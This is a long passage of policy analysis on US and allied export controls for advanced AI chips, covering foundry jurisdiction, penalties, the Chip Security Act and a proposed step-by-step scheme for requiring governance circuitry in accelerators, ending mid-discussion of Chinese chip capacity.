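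Car chips are harder to judge because some are powerful AI processors. A self-driving chip that performs 500 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,000. It falls under 3A090.a if its logic dies cover less than about 676 square millimetres, which they almost certainly would in a car. Even if it isn't marketed for data centres, a buyer could put it in one. A general exemption for car chips would therefore be a mistake, even though most chips in a car are harmless.

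South Korean packagers lose business they got because BIS trusted them. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the approved-packager route as a "fast track" for orders from foreign designers and reports concern about the effects on Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers. BIS closed the route to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in other countries. An approved packager can still attest to the transistor count of a German or South Korean design. But for a Chinese or Malaysian designer, the only remaining advantage of using an approved packager may be a better chance of getting a licence.

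The rule also affects designers in friendly countries. Israel is outside the country groups whose companies can become authorized, so Holland & Knight expect Israeli designers of advanced chips to face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. If an Israeli start-up has developed a real AI accelerator and wants TSMC to send the dies to a packager in Taiwan, TSMC now needs a licence, even if every finished chip will go to a data centre in Israel or Germany. TSMC could probably have done this without a licence while BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule. Nvidia's Israeli engineering teams don't have this problem because Nvidia is an approved designer.

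Including countries such as Singapore and Malaysia has a security rationale, because someone might set up a front company there to order chips for a Chinese buyer. The case for treating an established Israeli designer the same way is weaker. BIS could reduce the harm by approving such designers quickly, but its reviews were already slow, and the new rule gives more companies a reason to apply.

Even designers that can become authorized may soon depend on that review, because the 180-day limit on their status starts to matter after 31 December 2026. A German start-up whose 180 days ran out before BIS decided could still have an ordinary chip cleared on its transistor count, but TSMC would need a licence to deliver an accelerator anywhere.

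BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime.

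## Which foundries the United States and its partners can compel

The United States can require a licence even when TSMC sends wafers to a packager in Taiwan, mainly because of the machines in TSMC's factories.

### From an American machine to a Taiwanese chip

The foreign direct product rule has several versions. The one for AI chips is section 734.9(h) of the export regulations, which appears in BIS's *Part 734*. Suppose TSMC makes an accelerator die for the Israeli start-up that BIS has not approved, and wants to send it to a packager nearby. TSMC's lawyers would have to answer four questions:

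1. Is it the right kind of chip? The rule covers ECCN 3A090 and some related categories. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a, so a design that nobody has classified also counts.
2. Did US technology help to make it? One "major component" of the factory is enough, if that component is itself the direct product of certain US technology or software. The machine can come from a foreign supplier.
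3. Where is it going? The rule applies to "any location worldwide", so a delivery across town qualifies.
4. Does this delivery need a licence? The first three answers only put the chip under US jurisdiction. The licence requirement comes from other provisions, here the November 2026 one for designers without trusted status.

The second test is easy to meet. A major component is equipment "essential" to production, and BIS treats all equipment involved in any stage of production, including testing, as essential (Federal Register, 2022). A single American etching machine among hundreds of tools would therefore bring the factory's advanced chips under the rule. A chip can also meet the test without any such machine if it is the direct product of listed US technology or software.

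The worldwide scope matters because the Huawei version of the rule is narrower. It covers a chip only if the supplier has "knowledge" that Huawei is involved in the transaction or will use the chip in its products, and a front company exists to keep the foundry from knowing this. BIS kept the worldwide scope for AI chips when it rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

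### What would weaken the US claim

A foundry that tried to build a production line without US tools would have to replace every relevant machine, including the testers, with machines that are not direct products of the listed US technology. Buying machines with few American parts would not be enough, because this test concerns the technology behind the machine. The foundry would also have to make the chip itself without the listed US software and technology. Chinese foundries have a much stronger reason to try this than TSMC or Samsung, which would spend years requalifying processes that already work and gain little while their largest customers are American.

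American toolmakers cannot easily help foundries avoid US export rules by moving production abroad. Applied Materials, one of the largest toolmakers, began building machines in the United States and finished them in South Korea before selling them to the Chinese foundry SMIC. It argued that the Korean work made them foreign products. BIS rejected this argument, partly because nearly all the parts came from the United States, according to Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action*.

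Enforcement is a more immediate difficulty. BIS can investigate abroad, but under its regulations, officials should follow the host country's laws where possible. BIS depends heavily on Taiwanese cooperation to search a factory in Taiwan or question its staff.

The United States has penalised companies for deliveries that took place entirely abroad. In January 2026, the German engineering company Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million after its Shanghai subsidiary helped to transfer more than 800 items to a SMIC company within China. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) says the items included flowmeters and pressure transmitters, which are far less sensitive than an accelerator.

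### A chip that stays in America

Export law has a much larger gap at home. All items in the United States are subject to the export regulations, but the licence requirements for chips apply to three kinds of movement:

- An export is a shipment out of the United States.
- A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

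The table applies these definitions to dies or finished chips from TSMC.

| Delivery | Category | Can BIS require an export licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to a packager in Taiwan | In-country transfer | Yes |
| Taiwan to a packager in Malaysia | Reexport | Yes |
| Arizona to a packager in Taiwan | Export | Yes |
| Arizona to a buyer in Texas | None | No |
| Taiwan directly to a buyer in Texas | None, read literally | No |

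The foundry presumption has the same limit, because it applies only when a foundry or packager seeks to export or reexport a chip, or to transfer it within a foreign country. TSMC's Arizona factory could therefore sell a die with 44 billion transistors to an unknown company in Texas without having to count the transistors. A separate prohibition would bar the sale if TSMC knew that the buyer was about to smuggle the dies to China, but a smuggler could claim that they were for a data centre in Texas. TSMC might well check the buyer anyway, since it has good reason to avoid another case like Sophgo, but the presumption does not require it to.

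BIS now has some control over chips for American use because so much of the supply chain is in Taiwan. A die may pass from TSMC to a Taiwanese packager and then to a Taiwanese server maker before it reaches Texas. BIS will lose that control as production moves to the United States. TSMC is investing $265 billion in US chipmaking, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*.

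### What Congress would have to add

Requiring governance circuitry in every advanced accelerator would therefore need a new law. BIS could try to make the circuitry a condition of licences for in-country transfers in Taiwan, which would affect many chips bound for America. But a designer could avoid the condition by having TSMC package the chips and ship them directly to Texas. A court might also question an export agency's authority to regulate what Americans buy for use at home.

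Congress could close the domestic gap by regulating the manufacture of advanced accelerators, including those that are never exported. A law that covered only sales would not cover companies that make chips for themselves. Intel does this already, and Musk's Terafab is meant to supply his own companies.

The law would also need to cover imports. Otherwise, a designer could avoid its requirements by moving an order from Arizona to Taiwan and importing the finished chips. Import conditions would be consistent with other US plans for semiconductors. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has described a planned semiconductor tariff that would exempt companies committed to US manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

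An agency would need the power to inspect layouts at the foundry, protect the designers' secrets and punish violations. Even then, the domestic law would not cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a buyer in Germany. For that chip, the United States would have to use the foreign direct product rule or persuade Taiwan to impose the requirement itself.

### The partners' own powers

Taiwan can regulate TSMC's factories, whatever tools they contain, because the factories are on its territory. A shipment from Taiwan to Texas is also an export under Taiwanese law, so Taiwan's export rules could cover the last delivery in the table.

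Taiwan has so far used this power sparingly. It restricts sales to blacklisted companies such as Huawei, but sending AI chips to China without permission is not in itself a crime. So when Taiwanese authorities arrested suspected server smugglers in 2026, they relied on charges of falsifying documents, according to Asianet Newsable's *Taiwan Is Reportedly Proposing Tougher AI Chip Export Rules*.

Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said on 12 October 2026 that Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge semiconductors to its list of controlled goods. Sending restricted AI hardware to China would then be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. The penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*,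 Kung links the plan to commitments in a trade agreement with the United States, but he would not say when it would take effect.

The plan would make a difference in a case like Sophgo's, because it would no longer matter whether the Chinese customer was on a blacklist. The fine would be trivial for TSMC, about the price of nine wafers at $10,000 each, but managers would have to take the prison term seriously. It is unclear whether the new controls would apply to a die that first goes to a packager in Taiwan, or whether TSMC would have to check a customer's claims itself.

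South Korea also licenses exports of strategic goods under its own law, so it has a legal basis for controlling chips from Samsung's Korean factories. But it has no known equivalent of the US presumption that an unfamiliar advanced chip is an AI accelerator. Unless it adopts one, Samsung's duty to treat such chips as accelerators comes from US rules.

Japan's strongest power now is over chipmaking equipment. Japan added advanced lithography machines and other tools to its export control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September 2024, according to a note in the US regulations. Japan could also regulate foundries on its own soil, including Rapidus, a government-backed company developing a 2-nanometre process.

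The US rule for those lithography machines is a possible model for a shared foundry duty. BIS normally ignores small amounts of US content in foreign goods, but it counts even small amounts in certain machines destined for advanced chip factories, unless the country that first exports the machine already controls it. BIS could similarly defer to Taiwan or South Korea once they had an equivalent foundry rule. That would give them a reason to write one and leave enforcement to officials who can visit the factory.

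### What a foundry has to know

Under the US regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that a company consciously ignored facts or deliberately avoided learning them. If a TSMC manager suspected that Huawei was behind an order and chose not to investigate, TSMC could be liable as if the manager had known.

BIS can generally impose civil penalties for an unlicensed shipment even if the company made an honest mistake, unless the particular requirement depends on what the company knew. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

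In the Sophgo case, BIS would need evidence that TSMC knew or had reason to know of Huawei's role to show that TSMC broke the rule on supplying Huawei. It would not need that evidence to show that TSMC sent a Chinese customer a chip too powerful to ship without a licence. The die's performance is therefore probably the safer basis for a civil case.

The November 2026 rule requires companies that supply chips to foreign data centres to obtain information about how those data centres check their customers. If a data centre refuses, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) treats the refusal only as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping. BIS could write a similar rule for foundries, so that a customer's refusal to let the foundry analyse its layout would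 count against the order.

### The TSMC investigation and other penalties

In April 2025, TSMC was reported to face a possible penalty of $1 billion or more to settle a Commerce Department investigation of its work for Sophgo. Cao (2025), in *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*, noted that it was unclear how or when the matter would end. No settlement or penalty appears to have become public since.

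BIS often settles for less than the legal limit of twice the transaction value. In June 2026, Morales (2026) reported that Bosch, a German manufacturer that had supplied Huawei between 2020 and 2024, would pay a $36 million penalty for $72 million in "illicit" sales. The table compares that penalty with the two discussed above.

| Company | Value of transactions | Penalty | Share of twice the value |
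|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | About $126 million | About $252 million | 100% |
| Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | 25% |
| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 26% |

Exyte reported its own violations, which helped reduce its penalty. Applied Materials set up its Korean production specifically to avoid the licence requirement. TSMC's case may fall between the two, because it notified the US government in October 2024, but only after making millions of dies.

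At the Bosch rate, TSMC would pay a fine of about $250 million on orders worth $500 million. The maximum fine would be $1 billion, less than 2 percent of what TSMC expects to spend on factories and equipment in 2026. TSMC could afford either, but the maximum fine would exceed what it earned from the orders, so it should discourage similar business if TSMC expects to be caught.

### Easy to police, hard to punish

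A regulator can watch a handful of advanced foundries much more closely than hundreds of chip designers. If BIS exposes a front company, its owners can set up another with a new name and address. TSMC can't replace its factories that way, so it keeps the same compliance record and stays under the same regulator.

Enforcement is also faster at the foundry. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean buyer of Nvidia chips, over possible diversion. By late 2026 the government had announced a criminal investigation but no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. TSMC, by contrast, reportedly halted a whole class of Chinese orders within days of a new rule.

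John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in August 2026 that foundries had generally complied with the 2025 rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. That is encouraging because he opposes lax enforcement. But outsiders can't see which orders TSMC accepted, and TSMC's checks on Sophgo had also looked adequate to them before October 2024.

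The United States may need TSMC too much to punish it severely. If BIS cut TSMC off from American equipment and spare parts, it would also cut off the chip supply of Nvidia, Apple and most of the American AI industry. The government already treats advanced foundry capacity as scarce. A January 2026 licensing policy in the Federal Register requires companies that want to sell certain AI chips to China to show that the orders will not divert foundry capacity from American users. TSMC's planned US factories give Washington another reason to avoid a serious dispute.

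Taiwan and South Korea may find it even harder to punish their largest companies. South Korea imprisoned Samsung's leader, Lee Jae-yong, for bribery in 2021, then pardoned him in 2022, citing the needs of the economy.

The long silence over TSMC is weak evidence of this reluctance. Applied Materials settled in February 2026 over shipments that ended in 2022, so a case can take more than three years even without special treatment. BIS also imposed the maximum penalty on Applied Materials, although American chipmakers depend on the company's machines.

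Because the United States depends on these foundries, it mostly can't use the harshest punishments. BIS can still fine a foundry, require outside audits or seek charges against individual managers. It can also restrict the supply of American equipment to the foundries' Chinese factories. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix have needed annual US approval for those shipments since their standing permission expired at the end of 2025, according to a report reposted by SoylentNews. Refusing to renew TSMC's approval for its Nanjing plant would hurt the company without stopping production of Nvidia's accelerators in Taiwan.

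These smaller threats are probably enough to make TSMC turn away a little-known designer, whose business it can easily replace, but might not make it refuse an order from Nvidia, because the government would be asking TSMC to hold up chips that American companies are waiting for.

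## How foundries could be made to require governance circuitry

A foundry that had to reject every accelerator without governance circuitry might have to turn away Nvidia as well as little-known designers. The idea of such a requirement comes mainly from researchers who study how rival states could verify an agreement to limit AI development, and they describe it only briefly.

### Who has proposed checks at the factory

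Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, come closest to a direct proposal. Under chip manufacturing, they list a measure to "mandate and verify" that new AI chips have governance mechanisms, but they do not specify who would do the checking. They rate the measure's technological readiness as low, which in their scheme means that there are no working prototypes. They rate factory inspections, such as checks that a plant makes only authorised designs, as medium. The difference makes sense, because an inspector can tell that a factory is using an approved layout without knowing whether the circuits in it work as intended.

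Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that a chip's report of its own location is useful only if the chip left the factory with the correct mechanism and enough protection against tampering. They would have inspectors evaluate chip designs and test finished chips chosen at random.

Other proposals leave it unclear which company would be responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a Secure Chips Agreement among the states that host production of the latest AI chips. Those states could require hardware security features in the chips, but they could do so through designers as easily as through foundries. Barnett suggests that governments could require "chip manufacturers" to adopt monitoring measures, but people use that term for both TSMC and companies like Nvidia.

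Several plans would monitor foundries for other reasons:

- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would monitor the production of dies and HBM, then packaging, testing and server assembly, so that states know how many AI chips exist.
- *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would track each chip from the factory to a controlled data centre and halt production at any factory where this is impossible.
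- *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would use foundries' knowledge of chip designs to detect forbidden improvements in performance.

None of these passages calls for the foundry to look for governance circuitry. But checking for it would require the same inspections and production records, so a government that adopted one of these plans would already have part of what it needs.

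### The Chip Security Act

The closest US legislation is the Chip Security Act, which targets sellers. Senator Tom Cotton and several House members introduced it in May 2025 to stop AI chip smuggling, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

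The June version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to check whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It can be hardware, software or a periodic audit of the data centre, so a seller could comply without new circuitry.

The original text of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defines covered chips by export-control category, whoever designs them, so an exported Google TPU powerful enough to fall in the category would need a location-checking mechanism too. This would make it harder to avoid these checks by switching to another designer's chips, at least outside the United States.

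However, the June version has a list of things that the Act does not direct the Commerce Department to do. Four of them bear on foundries and circuitry:

- apply the requirements to a company that fabricates a chip, unless it also designed the chip
- mandate location verification that requires physical changes to hardware
- require mechanisms that may hinder the chip, such as a kill switch
- apply the requirements to chips in the United States

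TSMC would therefore have no duty under the Act to check for governance circuitry, though Intel could have duties for an accelerator it both designed and made. The list does not stop the department from using its powers under other laws, which Huizenga's bill expressly does not affect.

Foundries might have to help with record-keeping. The department could keep a record of the location and user of each exported chip, and it could require manufacturers to supply information for it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate of the committee's version, expects companies to have this information readily available and estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of only ten more full-time employees. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the bill for making the record optional, because the record could later help to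 verify a treaty. Rehman has no legal training, but the June text supports the reading that the record is optional.

The requirement due within a year also covers only techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. The department could require better mechanisms later, but its first assessment of them could take two years and the requirement another two. If Congress passed the Act in December 2026, those mechanisms might not be required until December 2030.

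In early December 2026 the Act was close to passing but not yet law. According to people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed had agreed to attach it to the final defence bill with minimal changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The Act's final wording could still differ from the June version.

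Nvidia has announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where its processors are. Eastland notes that an industry group including Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's requirement does not cover a company that switches to another designer's chips.

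### Seven steps from specification to audit

A foundry duty could be built from steps that chip companies already take. The table shows one way to arrange them.

| Step | Who acts | Evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a specification | Regulator or standards body | Numbered version with a set of tests | It suits GPUs but not other accelerators |
| 2. Provide a standard circuit block, or accept an equivalent | Foundry or block supplier; the designer, for an equivalent | Reference layout, or a laboratory report on the equivalent | One flaw affects every chip that uses the block |
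| 3. Check the layout at tape-out | Foundry | Signed record of the exact file | The block is there but doesn't work, or the file changes later |
| 4. Create identity keys during testing | Foundry or test company | One public key for each good die | Someone copies secret keys or registers false ones |
| 5. Activate the chip after packaging | Packager and registrar | List of the dies in each package | The packager makes a false declaration |
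| 6. Enter the chip in a register | Registrar | Record of the chip's design and first owner | Entries go out of date or reveal trade secrets |
| 7. Audit a sample | Independent inspectors | Test results from chips they chose | The samples are too few or too predictable |

The registrar would be a new body, either a government office or an organisation that several governments trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 possible mechanisms, compares a chip register to the accounts inspectors keep of nuclear material.

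Each foundry already gives its customers a process design kit, the files they need to design a chip for its factory, and could add the standard block to that kit. The block could come from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for a root of trust, the part of a chip that its other security functions depend on. Ansari reports that other researchers recommend these designs for governance hardware because anyone can examine them.

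### A start-up's accelerator goes through the steps

Suppose a start-up in Munich has designed a non-GPU accelerator for running language models. Its arithmetic units form a fixed grid, and software decides how data will move through them before a program starts. The start-up wants TSMC to make the chip, which has 40 billion transistors on a 500-square-millimetre die.

The specification is the first place where this could fail. If it required a count of GPU instructions, the start-up's chip would have none to count. The specification should therefore describe a result, such as that the chip can prove its identity and report, to within 2 percent, how many operations it has performed. O'Gara and colleagues also want mechanisms that can adapt to different chip designs.

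The start-up uses the standard block from TSMC's kit. Space is unlikely to be a problem. Ansari describes a security block design that needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 copies would use at most 400 million, or 1 percent of the transistors on this die. The start-up's engineers will probably find it harder to connect the block without slowing down the chip than to make room for it.

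At tape-out, TSMC's software looks for the block and compares it with the reference layout. This is much easier than working out what an unknown circuit does, because the block's exact shape is public. The software also follows the wires from the block to check that they reach a power supply, a clock signal and the arithmetic units. TSMC then computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, and signs it. If the start-up later changes the wiring to fix a bug, the fingerprint will no longer match and TSMC will have to repeat the check.

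TSMC makes 100 wafers with 110 dies on each, and 7,700 of the 11,000 dies work. During testing, each working die generates a pair of keys. The secret key never leaves the die. The public key goes to the registrar, which issues a certificate linking it to the approved layout. Anyone can use the public key to check that a signed reply came from that die.

A packager in Taiwan puts two dies in each package. Of the 3,850 packages, 3,700 pass their final test. The packager tells the registrar which dies are in each good package and receives an activation code for it. Until a die gets a valid code, its block keeps the arithmetic units switched off. The start-up declared a product with two dies, so the registrar would refuse a code for a package with four and ask for an explanation.

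The register now lists 3,700 accelerators containing 7,400 dies. The packager still has to account for the 300 dies in the failed packages, and TSMC has to account for the 3,300 that failed on the wafer. If the packager can produce only 200 of its 300, the inspectors know that 100 are missing, and they have the public keys of those 100. The missing dies have no activation code, so they should be of little use to whoever has them.

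Finally, inspectors test some of the finished accelerators. If a share *p* of the chips is faulty, the probability of finding at least one faulty chip in a random sample of *n* is about 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By testing 60 chips, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding a fault that affects 5 percent of all the chips. For the same chance of finding a fault that affects 1 percent, they would need to test about 300. The inspectors should choose the chips themselves, without warning. Rehman similarly argues that a company that knows the date of a data-centre audit under the Chip Security Act can move evidence beforehand.

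This calculation works for faults that affect only some chips, such as a batch with bad keys. If the start-up connected the block wrongly, all 3,700 accelerators have the same fault. Inspectors then need to examine only one chip, but their test must be able to detect the fault.

### Why the block may be there and not work

TSMC can confirm that the standard block is on the die and that wires connect it to other circuits. But the start-up decided what those circuits do, and it writes the software that runs the chip. The block could be placed where it misses some of the chip's activity or can't affect it. The software could also ignore the block or fail to pass on its reports.

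A chip can have useful circuitry that is unsuitable for enforcement. Nvidia's H100, for example, already has counters for its operations, memory use and power consumption. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for governance against a hostile owner, because Nvidia built them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Even if a foundry truthfully reported that the counters exist, a regulator couldn't rely on their readings.

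How much this matters depends on what the regulator wants the chip to do. A location check needs a secret key and a quick signed reply, so the block doesn't have to monitor what the chip is computing. The key only has to be on the computing die and impossible to extract. To measure the size of a training run, the block has to monitor all the relevant arithmetic, and to enforce a licence, it also has to be able to stop that arithmetic. The foundry's check is therefore most useful for verifying location and least useful for enforcing licences.

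The specification could make a useless block harder to hide. In the security-block design that Ansari describes, each of the thousands of blocks controls a piece of logic that the chip needs. A designer who bypassed the blocks would also have to replace that logic to keep the chip working properly, which would be a bigger change to the layout and easier for the foundry to notice.

Inspectors can also give the finished chip a task of known size. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices by the standard method takes about 2 trillion operations, and the chip's signed report should show roughly that number. But a chip could count correctly during the test and not afterwards. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Inspectors would do better to use varied tasks, including real customers' work, and to have the start-up's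 source code reviewed.

Even a thorough test covers only the software on the chip that day. The start-up can send its customers an update a month later, after TSMC's part has ended. A chip can refuse firmware that lacks a valid signature, but the start-up normally controls the signing key and can sign the update itself. The designer therefore needs duties of its own for as long as it supports the chip.

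### Where to put the circuitry

The start-up could leave its die almost unchanged and add a separate security chip. The best-known proposal of this kind is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or FlexHEG, a secure processor that monitors the AI chip. An enclosure around both can destroy the AI chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could fit one version of FlexHEG to existing chips, so this approach is probably the quickest way to cover designs already in production.

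However, a foundry that makes only the computing die never sees the security chip, so the packager would have to do the check. There are more packagers than advanced foundries, and some are in China. A buyer might also remove the security chip and keep the computing die. The start-up could prevent this with a circuit that stops the die from working alone, but then TSMC would have to check for that circuit at tape-out. Ansari adds that all the accelerator's data would pass through the security processor, and that nobody has published how much this would slow the accelerator down.

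A block on the die is harder to remove, and the foundry can see it. But it is difficult to change later, so if researchers broke its encryption method, the owner might have to replace the accelerator. The start-up would also have to redraw the block's connections for each new chip.

The third possibility is to put the main duty on the designer. Before tape-out, the start-up would give an independent laboratory its source code, its firmware and the final layout. The laboratory would check that the mechanism works and that the layout matches the source code, then sign the layout's fingerprint. TSMC would only have to confirm that the file it received has the same fingerprint. The laboratory could judge the mechanism far better than TSMC, because it would have the source code, which contains names and structure that the layout lacks.

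Certification could be slow. BIS has already struggled to review designers on time, and a technical review of a whole accelerator takes more work than reviewing a company. Nvidia could afford to wait or pay for priority, while a start-up might run out of money. The regulator would need to approve several laboratories and set a deadline for their decisions. Changes that don't affect the governance block could get a shorter review.

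A block on the die combined with certification seems the best arrangement for new accelerators. The laboratory checks whether the mechanism works, and the foundry makes sure that only the certified file is manufactured. TSMC would still have to screen for accelerators whose designers claim they need no certificate, which is harder.

### How soon it could be ready

The parts of the system are at very different stages. The table gives published estimates.

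| Part | Readiness or time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Engineering work but no fundamental research | Ansari |
| Software-based location checks | Engineering work but no fundamental research | Ansari |
| One version of FlexHEG | Less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| On-chip measurement of computing | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari |
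| Checking that new chips have the mechanisms | Not even working prototypes | Barnett and colleagues |

If leading chip companies began developing on-chip measurement in January 2027, they would finish between mid-2028 and the start of 2031. The chips would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari warns that manufacturing might no longer be concentrated in so few companies by then, which would remove the main reason for putting the duty on foundries.

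The FlexHEG estimate, which Scher and Thiergart published in November 2024, may be optimistic. In 2026 Barnett still wanted monitoring mechanisms to move "beyond prototypes and demonstrations", though this doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since it was about how long the work would take once somebody did it. Ansari also cites FlexHEG's designers, who wrote that strong physical security could take several years.

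A regulator could start before the whole system is ready. A first specification could require every advanced accelerator to have three features the H100 already has: secret keys written into the chip at manufacture, a check that its firmware has a valid signature, and the chip's ability to sign reports about itself. These would be enough for a basic location check. According to research Ansari cites, setting up and running the network of servers for such checks would cost less than $1 million over several years.

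The Munich start-up could probably add these features in its next chip, especially if it could use an open-source block. It would need advance notice, because adding them after tape-out would mean paying for new masks and restarting production. The regulator could apply the first specification to chips that tape out at least 18 months after its publication, and later add a requirement to measure computing. The rule would not affect accelerators already in use, but it would make it harder for buyers of new chips to avoid location checks by switching from Nvidia to another supplier.

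### What if the foundry cheats?

Under these rules TSMC would approve layouts, make the dies and handle the keys, so a dishonest manager could do a lot of damage, for example by making unreported wafers or approving a layout that should have failed. A government could also order TSMC to do either in secret. The start-up and its customers might worry instead that TSMC had added a hidden way to control the chip.

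Dividing the work helps. In the example, the dies create their own secret keys and the registrar issues the certificates, so TSMC has no list of secrets to steal. The packager keeps a separate count of the dies, and inspectors could compare both counts with the factory's records of wafers and machine use. If TSMC made 10 extra wafers of the start-up's chip, it would have about 770 good dies without certificates or activation codes.

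This would not stop a foundry willing to change the masks and leave out the lock. To catch that, somebody would have to inspect the factory or take apart chips bought on the open market, as TechInsights did with Huawei's. Ansari recommends aiming for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with, and the same standard is sensible for foundries.

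Some companies, such as Intel, both design chips and run foundries. A manager at such a company could be responsible for an accelerator's launch date and also for the factory that is supposed to reject the chip if it breaks the rules. These companies would need an outside laboratory and regular inspections even if TSMC were allowed to do some of its own checking.

Foreign buyers also have to trust whoever controls activation. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including possible tracking and remote shutdown. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets one government disable their chips, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how several governments could share that power.

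A single activation before sale would be easier to accept than a licence that needs renewal. Once the start-up's accelerator had its code, the registrar could not switch it off, so a customer in India or Brazil would not depend on Washington's goodwill to keep a data centre running. The drawback is that the registrar also couldn't switch off an accelerator that someone later smuggled to a forbidden buyer. That is probably acceptable for a first foundry rule, since location checks could still reveal that the chip had gone missing.

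## What foundry enforcement cannot reach

Nothing in the Munich example would apply to an accelerator that Huawei designs and SMIC makes in Shanghai. SMIC uses American machines, so the US claims jurisdiction over its chips too. But BIS has no practical way to inspect SMIC's factories, and SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, so a threat to cut it off has less force than the same threat against TSMC.

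### What China can make

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces chips in the 7-nanometre class, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. SMIC does not publish its advanced capacity, and outside estimates differ by a factor of about three.

| Estimate by | What it covers | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei | China's most advanced chips, at about 7 nm and 5 nm | Under 20,000 in February 2026 |
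| SemiAnalysis | SMIC at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 |
| UBS | All Chinese production at 28 nm and below | 30,000 to 50,000 |

The Nikkei figure comes from Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), and the UBS figure from Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. UBS's figure includes older processes, so it should be much higher than the others, but it is about the same as SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC's best lines alone. At least one of those two is probably wrong.

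Some evidence favors the lower estimates. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the company had bought some key machines in advance but might lack the supporting equipment needed to form them into production lines this year. China's reported target of 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one or two years therefore looks ambitious.

Huawei is also building its own manufacturing capacity. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis cited reports that factories built for Huawei could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. This doesn't seem to have happened. Huawei-linked companies such as PengXinWei were still building pilot lines early in 2026, and SMIC was still the only volume producer in August. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated plants whose ownership is unclear.

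Yield is even less certain than capacity. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026) repeats a rumour that SMIC's 7-nanometre process has a yield of 30 percent. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, a 70 percent yield for a Huawei phone processor with a 137-square-millimetre die. At that defect rate, if defects land at random, the yield would be about 35 percent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 950 and 18 percent for a die as large as the 910C's.

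These yields would explain why Huawei chose smaller dies. A wafer holds about 140 of the 400-square-millimetre dies, of which 49 would work, enough for 24 two-die processors. A wafer of the larger dies would have 14 working dies, enough for seven such processors.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will produce about four times as many, and each is much more powerful. Huawei's output would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

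### Dies or memory?

A finished Ascend 910C or 950 needs two good computing dies and enough memory. The scarcer of the two limits Huawei's output:

finished processors = the smaller of (good dies ÷ 2 × packaging survival) and (processors the memory can equip)

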